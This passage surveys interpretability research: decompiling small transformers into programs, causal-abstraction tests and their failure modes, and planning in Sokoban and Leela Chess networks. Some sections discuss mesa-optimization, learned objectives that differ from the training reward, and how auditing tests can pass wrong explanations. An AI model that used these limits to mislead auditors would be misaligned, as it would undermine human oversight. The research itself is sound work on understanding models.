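
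Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and named it an *induction head*, but here the pipeline recovered it automatically. The program also shows why repeated symbols would be a problem. If 40 appeared twice in the list, two positions would have the label 40, and line 4 would blend the symbols found there. When a list can repeat single symbols but not pairs, the extracted programs match on the two latest symbols instead of just the latest one.

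The text of a program in this form separates procedure from content. In a task where the network counts from one number up to another, one line projects the token through a matrix that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. The matrix is a table of successors, and the line that applies it is a step in the procedure. For the language of strings made of some a's, then some b's, and so on up to e, the whole program is a table of which letters may follow which. But the separation may not extend to the weights. The successor table is a product of the matrices that encode and decode symbols, which the network also uses elsewhere, so an engineer could not change one entry by editing a single weight. Huang and colleagues report no edits of this kind.

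### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. They started position numbers at random offsets during training, so the training data covered every position number but included no long inputs. A network that remains accurate on the longer inputs has *length-generalized*.

On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network length-generalized, and the pipeline decompiled networks for all eight. These tasks were two versions of majority voting on bits, finding the most frequent letter, sorting, counting, and copying forwards, backwards and with unique pairs. On the other three tasks (binary addition, copying with unrestricted repeats, and parity), no network length-generalized and the pipeline produced no programs. The parity task is to decide whether a string has an even number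 of 1s, which a two-state automaton can do. The transformer was right on 94% of strings at training lengths and 63% at lengths from 101 to 150.

Results on 17 formal languages were more mixed. Fourteen of the networks generalized to inputs longer than those in training, and the pipeline decompiled nine of them. It failed on the three networks that did not generalize this way.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. The program for finding the most frequent letter, for example, doesn't refer to the string's length, so a network that runs it on 50 letters will also run it on 150. A network that had only learned regularities specific to short strings might fail on longer ones. Earlier work had shown that transformers could run such programs and tended to generalize where a short program existed. The extracted programs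 are more direct evidence that trained networks do run them.

Retraining ten networks per task with different random seeds gave mixed support for the link between length generalization and decompilability. On the most frequent letter task, all ten networks length-generalized and could be decompiled. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across these networks, but all seven reduced to the same program. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalized, but the pipeline decompiled only seven. On the interleaved majority task, it decompiled two networks that had not met the standard for length generalization.

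Whether a network can be decompiled may also depend on how long it has trained. After 1,400 steps, a network learning to copy without repeats was 99.9% accurate on inputs of the lengths it was trained on and 81% accurate on the longest inputs, but it could not yet be decompiled. By the end of training, it was 99% accurate on the longest inputs and could be decompiled. Similarly, Merrill and Tsilivis found that an automaton became easier to extract from recurrent networks after the errors had stopped.

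### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues argue that many failures occur because the network has no short program to extract, as when it relies on heuristics that work only at familiar lengths. The test could also be unfair, because the program must reproduce the network's erratic behaviour on long inputs as well as its correct behaviour on short ones. They checked this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, requiring a match only up to length 50. Three became decompilable. Replacing the layer-norm divisors with constants still left almost no match in the other three, so their computation seems complicated even where their answers are right.

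The five formal languages where a network generalized and the pipeline failed are harder to explain in this way. In all five the layer-norm assumption broke down. One was the fourth Tomita language, which forbids three 0s in a row and needs only a small automaton. Another was nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. The pipeline succeeded at depths two, four and twelve, and the depth-four program is simple:

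- It averages over the whole input to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is only ever one start marker, so its share serves as the unit for counting.
- It allows another opening bracket if the openings exceed the closings by less than four units, a closing bracket if there are more openings than closings, and the end of the string if the two are equal.

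For example, after two openings and a closing, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is one. Depth three doesn't require a different procedure, and the depth-three network made no errors at any tested length. The most likely explanation is that the network runs a similar program that the method failed to find.

For another of the five, the method may have been right to find no program. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which only 2s follow the last 0. Theory indicates that C-RASP, a dialect restricted to counting and comparing, cannot express it. The network scored 100%, but Huang and colleagues note that they did not design a hard test set for this language, so the network may have been using a shortcut that the test didn't expose. An auditor would need such evidence, from theory or from related networks, to tell why a decompilation failed.

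A successful decompilation can still leave part of the procedure unexplained. The program for strings consisting only of an even number of a's finds the position of the start marker and passes it, along with the current position, to an MLP that matches nothing in the library. Sample inputs show that the MLP allows the string to end at every second position. The interesting part of the computation is how the MLP determines those positions, and the program leaves that as a learned function.

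### Networks built to be readable

Other researchers make extraction easier by changing the network or its representation. MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis; Michaud and colleagues, 2024) works on trained recurrent networks. According to *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an added autoencoder approximates the hidden states by integers, much as bottlenecks did for the Atari players. *Symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits data, then turns the network's behaviour into code.

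Zhang and colleagues build discreteness into a new architecture, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result instead of adding it to the existing numbers. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP normally reads two numbers and computes a third. At the start of training, every component reads a soft mixture of inputs, which hardens into a definite choice as a temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1. After training, the researchers test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window, and they use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP.

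On a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplified to

y(t) = x(t) + x(t−1) − 2x(t)x(t−1),

which is correct for all four combinations of bits. Across 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, and MIPS was perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, to which MIPS does not apply. Its worst result was 2% accuracy, on a task about motion in a magnetic field. The benchmark favours the method somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

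Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pooling information from many positions may take more layers as the input grows, because each head in the Discrete Transformer fetches a single value. An ordinary head can average a whole string in one step, and the most-frequent-letter program does only that. The architecture also influences which procedure the network learns. The Discrete Transformer found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic when it had MLPs, but learned to use attention when the researchers removed them. The extracted program is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would do on the same task.

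OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), come closer to ordinary language models. Gao and colleagues trained them with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned them to the parts needed for simple tasks. The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow by hand, though they were not programs. Increasing the share of zeros made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Larger models improved that trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

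### Large language models

The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers and a stream of at most 256 numbers, and each had learned a single task. They also used absolute position encodings, as GPT-2 does, while most current language models use other schemes. Larger models would be harder to decompile. The calculation that gives 16 million lines for four layers of four heads gives more than 10³² for the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but only if the first stage removes most of the connections. The tables would also grow. A select matrix for the sorting task has about 150 rows and columns, while one for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries.

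Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data involve grammar, facts about the world and many different tasks. They find it more plausible that the model contains short programs for particular jobs. Their best evidence is induction heads, which occur in real language models and do what the first four lines of the copying program do. No one has yet shown that the pipeline can isolate such a program from everything else a language model computes.

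## When several algorithms fit the same network

A program can pass the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues set for decompiled transformers and still reach its answers by different steps from the network. For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers computes a + b and then adds c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. They differ only in the intermediate value and give the same output for every input, so testing outputs cannot show which one a network runs.

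*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing claims about such intermediate values. The researcher writes an algorithm as a set of variables, matches each variable to some part of the network, and makes corresponding changes to both. If the outputs always agree after these changes, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and that whether it does so depends on which kinds of matching are allowed.

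### Swapping an intermediate value

The usual change is to replace an intermediate value from one input with the corresponding value from another. This works like patching, except that the algorithm gives an expected result in advance. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 6, 9. The value of a + b is 3 on the base and 10 on the source. If the first algorithm runs on the base but receives the source's value of a + b, it returns 10 + 3 = 13. If the second algorithm runs on the base but receives the source's value of b + c, which is 15, it returns 1 + 15 = 16.

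The researcher runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold a + b from the source run into the base run. If the network then outputs 13, it matches the first algorithm's prediction. An output of 6, the base total, would mean that these activations make no difference, and 19 would suggest that they carry the whole source total. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

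A network may spread a + b across several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds (a + b) + c, another holds (a + b) − c, and the network reads its answer from the first. The two neurons hold (6, 0) on the base input and (19, 1) on the source input. Copying the first neuron's value from source to base changes the answer to 19, and copying the second leaves it at 6, so neither swap replaces a + b alone. But if the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures a + b and the other measures c. Swapping only the a + b coordinate and rotating back gives (13, 7), and the network answers 13.

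*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a function, the *alignment map*, until swaps in the rotated space produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier used it on a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. They could not find groups of neurons that held the verdict on each pair, but they found the two verdicts after a rotation. The method is risky because it trains the map to make the algorithm fit.

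### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values in the first formula ("a or b" and "a and b") are both 1, while those in the second are both 0.

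They first started from the network and looked for an algorithm. They enumerated every *circuit*, a subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to output, and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of labelling each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network with six hidden neurons.

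They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons where swaps always had the effect one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on the swap test was not enough to identify the algorithm or its location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

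XOR is an unusually easy test to pass by accident because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs. A richer task should eliminate more candidates, and Méloux and colleagues did find fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. These experiments show that passing the tests doesn't prove a candidate is the network's algorithm. The tests are still useful because a candidate that fails a swap is wrong.

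Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between the explanations, and ask why one should be rejected merely because it needs one more node than another. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, and accepting any that lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer with a fixed task, but an auditor also has to predict behaviour on untested inputs.

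### Maps that do the work themselves

Kolen had objected that the complexity of a machine extracted from a recurrent network can come from how the observer divides up its states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something similar about alignment maps. If the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

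- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. The result depends largely on the second and third. Because each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify which inputs are involved in a swap. Because every possible output has activations that produce it, the map can then set the network to activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts, in effect running the algorithm itself.

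The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping this variable's value between prompts should make the model name the other person.

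When the alignment map was a neural network, the swaps succeeded every time on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before, during and after that learning. Because the score was the same before and after the model learned the task, it is not evidence of what the model learned. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

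Maps of this kind are sometimes hard to find. On the task with two pairs of objects, swaps for an algorithm that copies the first object scored near chance. But maps for the two other algorithms on the same task did well, and one of them scored over 80% even on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty as a sign that such maps exist in principle but are hard to learn, which is too strong as a general claim given these results.

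### Separating the network from the map

One response is to restrict the map, for example to rotations or other linear maps. This is reasonable because later layers can easily read a value that lies along a direction. In the Pythia experiments, a linear map's score roughly followed the model's ability during training. But a restricted map can miss a variable the network really uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that memorise a list by storing each symbol as a direction and its place in the list as a size, which no linear map can separate.

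Linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a procedure it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves as before. Another direction in the model makes the next verb plural when its value is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that this value is −0.5 for a singular subject. "The man" is then at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5). Replacing the value for "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with the value for "the woman" moves "the man" to (0, 0.5), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which it doesn't.

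The same thing happened in a real model. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues found a "feature" in a Pythia model by which feminine subjects take plural verbs. That rule is implausible, but they were equally successful with a plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Given 27 + 64, Llama 3.1-8B should answer 91. If "no carry" is swapped in from the sum 18 + 11, a model using the school method should answer 81. Their map reliably produced such changes, although rotations alone had failed.

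If the carry is stored in a particular place, removing it should spoil the model's sums. But accuracy barely changed when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. It was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same when they removed two random dimensions. Other components may have compensated, and the model may represent the carry elsewhere in a non-linear form. Still, the swap had succeeded through a part of the network that addition hardly needs. Removing the proposed variable is an easy check, and a high swap score shouldn't be trusted much without it.

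Another check is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to train it. In the Pythia experiments, most of the swaps failed when the map was tested on new names. A map that works for Juana and Kristi but not for two new people is fitted to particular names and doesn't identify a variable for who is giving. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of test. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, but they think an explanation is good only if it predicts behaviour in new cases. If a network compares each pair of objects and then compares the results, it should handle arrows as well as faces once it can distinguish up from down. They expect simple, general algorithms to predict new cases best, because learning systems tend to arrive at compact solutions.

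These replies to the theorem are good enough for practical work. If the map is linear and works on new inputs, and an ablation has the predicted effect, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a different algorithm might still have passed the same tests.

### Networks without a tidy procedure

All of this assumes that there is a compact algorithm to find. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models instead do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classified individual neurons by simple rules, such as whether the result lies in a certain range or has a certain pattern of digits. For example, on 27 + 64, some neurons might make results from 85 to 95 more likely, while others make results ending in 1 more likely. Only 91 satisfies both rules, so the model could reach the right answer without carrying.

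Later work makes it unsafe to treat the bag of heuristics as the settled account of arithmetic in language models. In 2025, Levy and Geva reported that language models represent numbers by their digits in base 10, while Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that the models use trigonometry to add. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. These accounts may not all conflict, since heuristics could operate on digits, and different models or tasks could call for different methods.

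The 2024 finding still means that we can't infer from a model's correct sums that it uses the addition method taught in schools. Its procedure can still be described as a list of heuristics, but the list is long, has no single carrying step that someone could inspect or edit, and gives little reason to expect right answers on unfamiliar kinds of sums.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the trouble is much more general. Under their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split what should be one function into several redundant pieces and tangle those pieces with unrelated functions. In the capitals example, a fractured network might use one test for whether a country is in Europe for some countries and a different test for the rest. Deleting one test would leave the other running. If the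 network were also entangled, the deletion might change its answer about the capital of Peru.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that ordinary testing would mostly miss this. The hypothesis describes a tendency. If it held everywhere, edits to a network's procedure would rarely be selective, but there is some evidence against that. The filter heads in Llama-70B used one mechanism for several different criteria, although they failed on rhymes. A network is probably more fractured for some functions than for others, in which case researchers have to check each procedure they want to edit.

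### Explanations that no person can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain the structure of a network even if it is too complicated for people to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations written in a formal language, possibly as long and unreadable as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to answer questions about the network, such as how often its outputs would be catastrophic.

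Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so an auditor who tested random inputs would need around 10¹⁸ of them to see the catastrophe once. An auditor who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a general claim of this kind. It holds that every network has an explanation, of a size at most proportional to its own, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing does in the same time. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimate should satisfy

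(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the outputs).

With ε = 0.01, for example, the algorithm may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. An explanation could meet this requirement trivially by containing the answer, so the full version requires good estimates across many randomly chosen contexts. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, the algorithm needs a structural reason to assume that it outputs 1 on others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and presents the principle as a belief that guides its research, not as a theorem. Its results so far include problems such as estimating what share of points satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, which is much simpler than analyzing a language model.

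If the principle is right, having many valid explanations does no harm, because any explanation with accurate estimates is sufficient. The principle would also let an auditor deal with a network that consists of many heuristics. But it would not give the auditor a procedure that a person can check step by step, or a reason to think that the part of the network that selects the next step is separate from the facts it uses.

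## Planning inside Sokoban and chess networks

Good play in many games depends on what will happen several moves later, so researchers have looked inside game-playing networks for a procedure that works out moves in advance. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. The standard levels have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

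Taufeeque and colleagues trained a recurrent network with about 1.29 million weights to play Sokoban, using a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. The network learned from reward alone. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The design includes no planning routine and no model for predicting what a move will do.

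The core of the network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 grids, called *channels*, with one number for each square of the board. To update a number, the layer mostly combines the numbers in a 3-by-3 block around its square, using a small table of weights, called a *kernel*, that is the same everywhere on the board.

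### A plan in the activations

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read from this network the direction in which a box would next leave each square, if one ever did. Together, the probe's outputs for all the squares form a plan for the boxes. The probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They then edited the activations to change the plan. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is p·h. The edit

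h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

raises that score to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change to h. On steps sampled from hard levels, edits to the box plan had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The network seemed to resist directions that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the player's own route worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

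Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had much more success with the player's route in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own network of the same design and built levels in which the player, or a box, could take either a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in about 30% of levels for the player and between 4% and 32% for the box.

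The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route at every step, in levels that had an alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the box or player currently occupied, in levels where most alternatives were bad. When they stopped intervening, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it. Both experiments show that the plan affects what the network does, and the second also shows that the network keeps revising the plan.

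### Pacing

When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the same starting position for six extra steps before letting it move, the plan they decoded with the probe became longer and more accurate, and the network solved 4.7% more levels. Without the extra time, its usual mistake on these additional levels was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The network has also learned to take extra time to plan. The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step loses 0.1 points. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm. The plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other levels, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed moves and false alarms) of 51% compared with 68%. F1 also rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.

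Those figures are correlations, but interventions support the same conclusion. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the player then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the network mostly uses the cycles as time to compute. Its behaviour therefore shows part of its control structure, namely when it stops deliberating and acts.

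### Larger puzzles

The network's output stage, which contains about 0.8 million of its weights, accepts only boards of the size used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer. The probe picked the same move as the original output stage 77.9% of the time. With it, the recurrent layers solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes seen in training.

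On a simple zigzag corridor, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, no matter how long it waited. Its procedure evidently works on more than one board size, but some part of it fails over longer distances.

### Path channels

The probes had revealed the plan without explaining how the network makes it. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many of them could be read directly. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square. They sorted the channels by hand:

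| Channels | Number | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will go, one direction per channel |
| Player movement | 10 | Where the player will go, one direction per channel |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move to make now |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

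The first three groups are the *path channels*, which hold the plan. To test this, the researchers erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to there being more path channels.

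Editing the path channels also changed the player's route more reliably than editing along the probe's directions (a 53.2% success rate compared with 20.7%). For boxes, the improvement was slight (86.3% compared with 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error).

Short-term path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and long-term channels hold later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers to a short-term channel.

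### How a path grows

Suppose a box is on square A. Square B is below A, C is below B, D is to the right of C, and the target is to the right of D. The solution is to push the box down twice, then right twice, so the finished plan has high values at A and B in a "down" channel and at C and D in a "right" channel.

The network builds the path from both ends. Kernels that read the board activate the "down" channel at A, where the box is, and the "right" channel at D, from which a push would put the box on the target. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen both pieces. A forward kernel copies "down" from A to B, the square the box would reach next. A backward kernel copies "right" from D to C, the square the box would have come from. The pieces join into a complete path. Other kernels make turns by passing activation between channels for different directions, but their weights are smaller, so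 a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

Negative values at walls and other boundaries stop a path from growing through them. Where several directions compete at one square, their short-term channels subtract from each other until only the strongest remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this *winner-takes-all* mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but one took over within two steps. When they removed the kernels that connected the two directions, both routes stayed active.

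### A dead end

The same kernels can also remove a path. Take a row of squares in which r(x) is the value of a "right" channel at square x. With invented weights, and leaving out several parts of the real calculation, the update could be

new r(x) = 0.8 × r(x−1) + 0.8 × r(x+1).

The first term extends a path forwards and the second extends it backwards. Suppose a path runs from a box at square 1 through squares 2 and 3, with a value of 1 at each, and meets a wall at square 4. Signals from the board hold the box's square at 1 and the wall's square at −3. On the first update, square 3 becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.6. On the next, the negative value spreads back to square 2, which becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1.6) = −0.48, and the path is erased.

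Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in the real network on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target came to a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn left. It went straight because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. It then met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the path at the junction, until the left branch became active. That branch connected with the path growing from the box, which solved the level.

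They then made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the bad branch, and its plan went through the wall. They repeated the intervention across 512 other levels, at points where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, including the competition between directions.

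### What separates and what doesn't

The current plan is in the activations, and the procedure that builds it is in the weights. The edits to path channels changed the plan and left the procedure alone, but researchers can also change the procedure. Paths failed on large boards because a path's values faded as it grew longer, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. A factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one large level. These tests used levels the original network had failed, so they don't show whether the edit harmed its play on ordinary ones.

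The rules of the game are harder to separate from the procedure. A forward kernel for "right" encodes the Sokoban rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the network lengthens its plan by applying those same weights. A hand-written planner would keep the rule separate from the step that lengthens the plan.

Much of the computation remains unexplained. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, it isn't known what makes the network switch from one box to another, as it sometimes does mid-plan to save walking. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, can also change which plan it adopts. The main parts of the account aren't specific to one training run, since Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and signs of competition between directions in four more networks that they trained from different random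 starting weights.

### Is it a learned optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues described as a possibility in 2019. They cite its planning process and what they regard as a learned value function. In their account, the numbers in the path channels resemble estimates of how good each push would be. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network selects the strongest path.

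This is more evidence of search than the 2024 study had found. That study looked for several plans held at once, and for a value the network used to choose between them, and found neither. It concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search. The 2025 work found competing pieces of path and a mechanism that selects among them. Bush and colleagues count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. The backtracking experiment is good evidence that the network evaluates plans in this way, for which they had relied mainly on pictures of plans changing.

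But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to represent an objective explicitly, and the evidence that this network does so is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network picked the longer path when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter path when the longer one had three squares to go and the shorter one had two. It normally picks short routes only because they tend to connect first. The training reward penalized every step, but the path values don't represent that penalty.

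Taufeeque and colleagues read this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. It could equally mean that the network has no separate objective, only a way of spreading activation that usually produces good routes. They call the algorithm "planning-like" in their abstract, which fits the evidence better. The network builds partial plans, drops the ones that fail and chooses among the rest, but nobody has found where it stores what counts as a good plan.

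### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, is harder to study than the Sokoban network, which is small and has grids that line up with the board. Leela's transformer has 109 million weights and 15 layers, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The engine combines this network with an external search program that explores many lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network alone still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

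Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela learned from search results. It was trained largely to predict which moves the search program had favoured in earlier games, so any look-ahead it does may be a compressed imitation of that program.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. The weaker network's failure suggests that simple rules of thumb aren't enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, it should have some information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

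To test this, they patched activations from a slightly altered board into the network's run on the original board, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

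They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting the entry for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, for instance by linking squares that are a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a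 copy of the network with random weights.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move in positions of this kind. But the puzzles are atypical, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the winning line, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares that line with others, which would count as search.

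They expect their work to inform research and discussion, not to affect society directly, and say that it allows no immediate conclusions about language models. But they suggest that networks like Leela could be used to study the risks of learned optimization.

### More than one line of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes could still extract some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The layer-12 head seemed to respond more to a pattern of play than to a particular number of moves ahead. It was most active when two successive moves landed on the same square and the next landed elsewhere, whether these were moves one to three or three to five. One would expect a general procedure to have a reusable step like this, but the network seems to have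 several. A different head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't end in checkmate.

Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela gave two moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, so later moves in both lines affect the decision. But a network could produce this result by adding up separate evidence for each move, without comparing their outcomes. Cruz accepts that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

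### Right answers that the network discards

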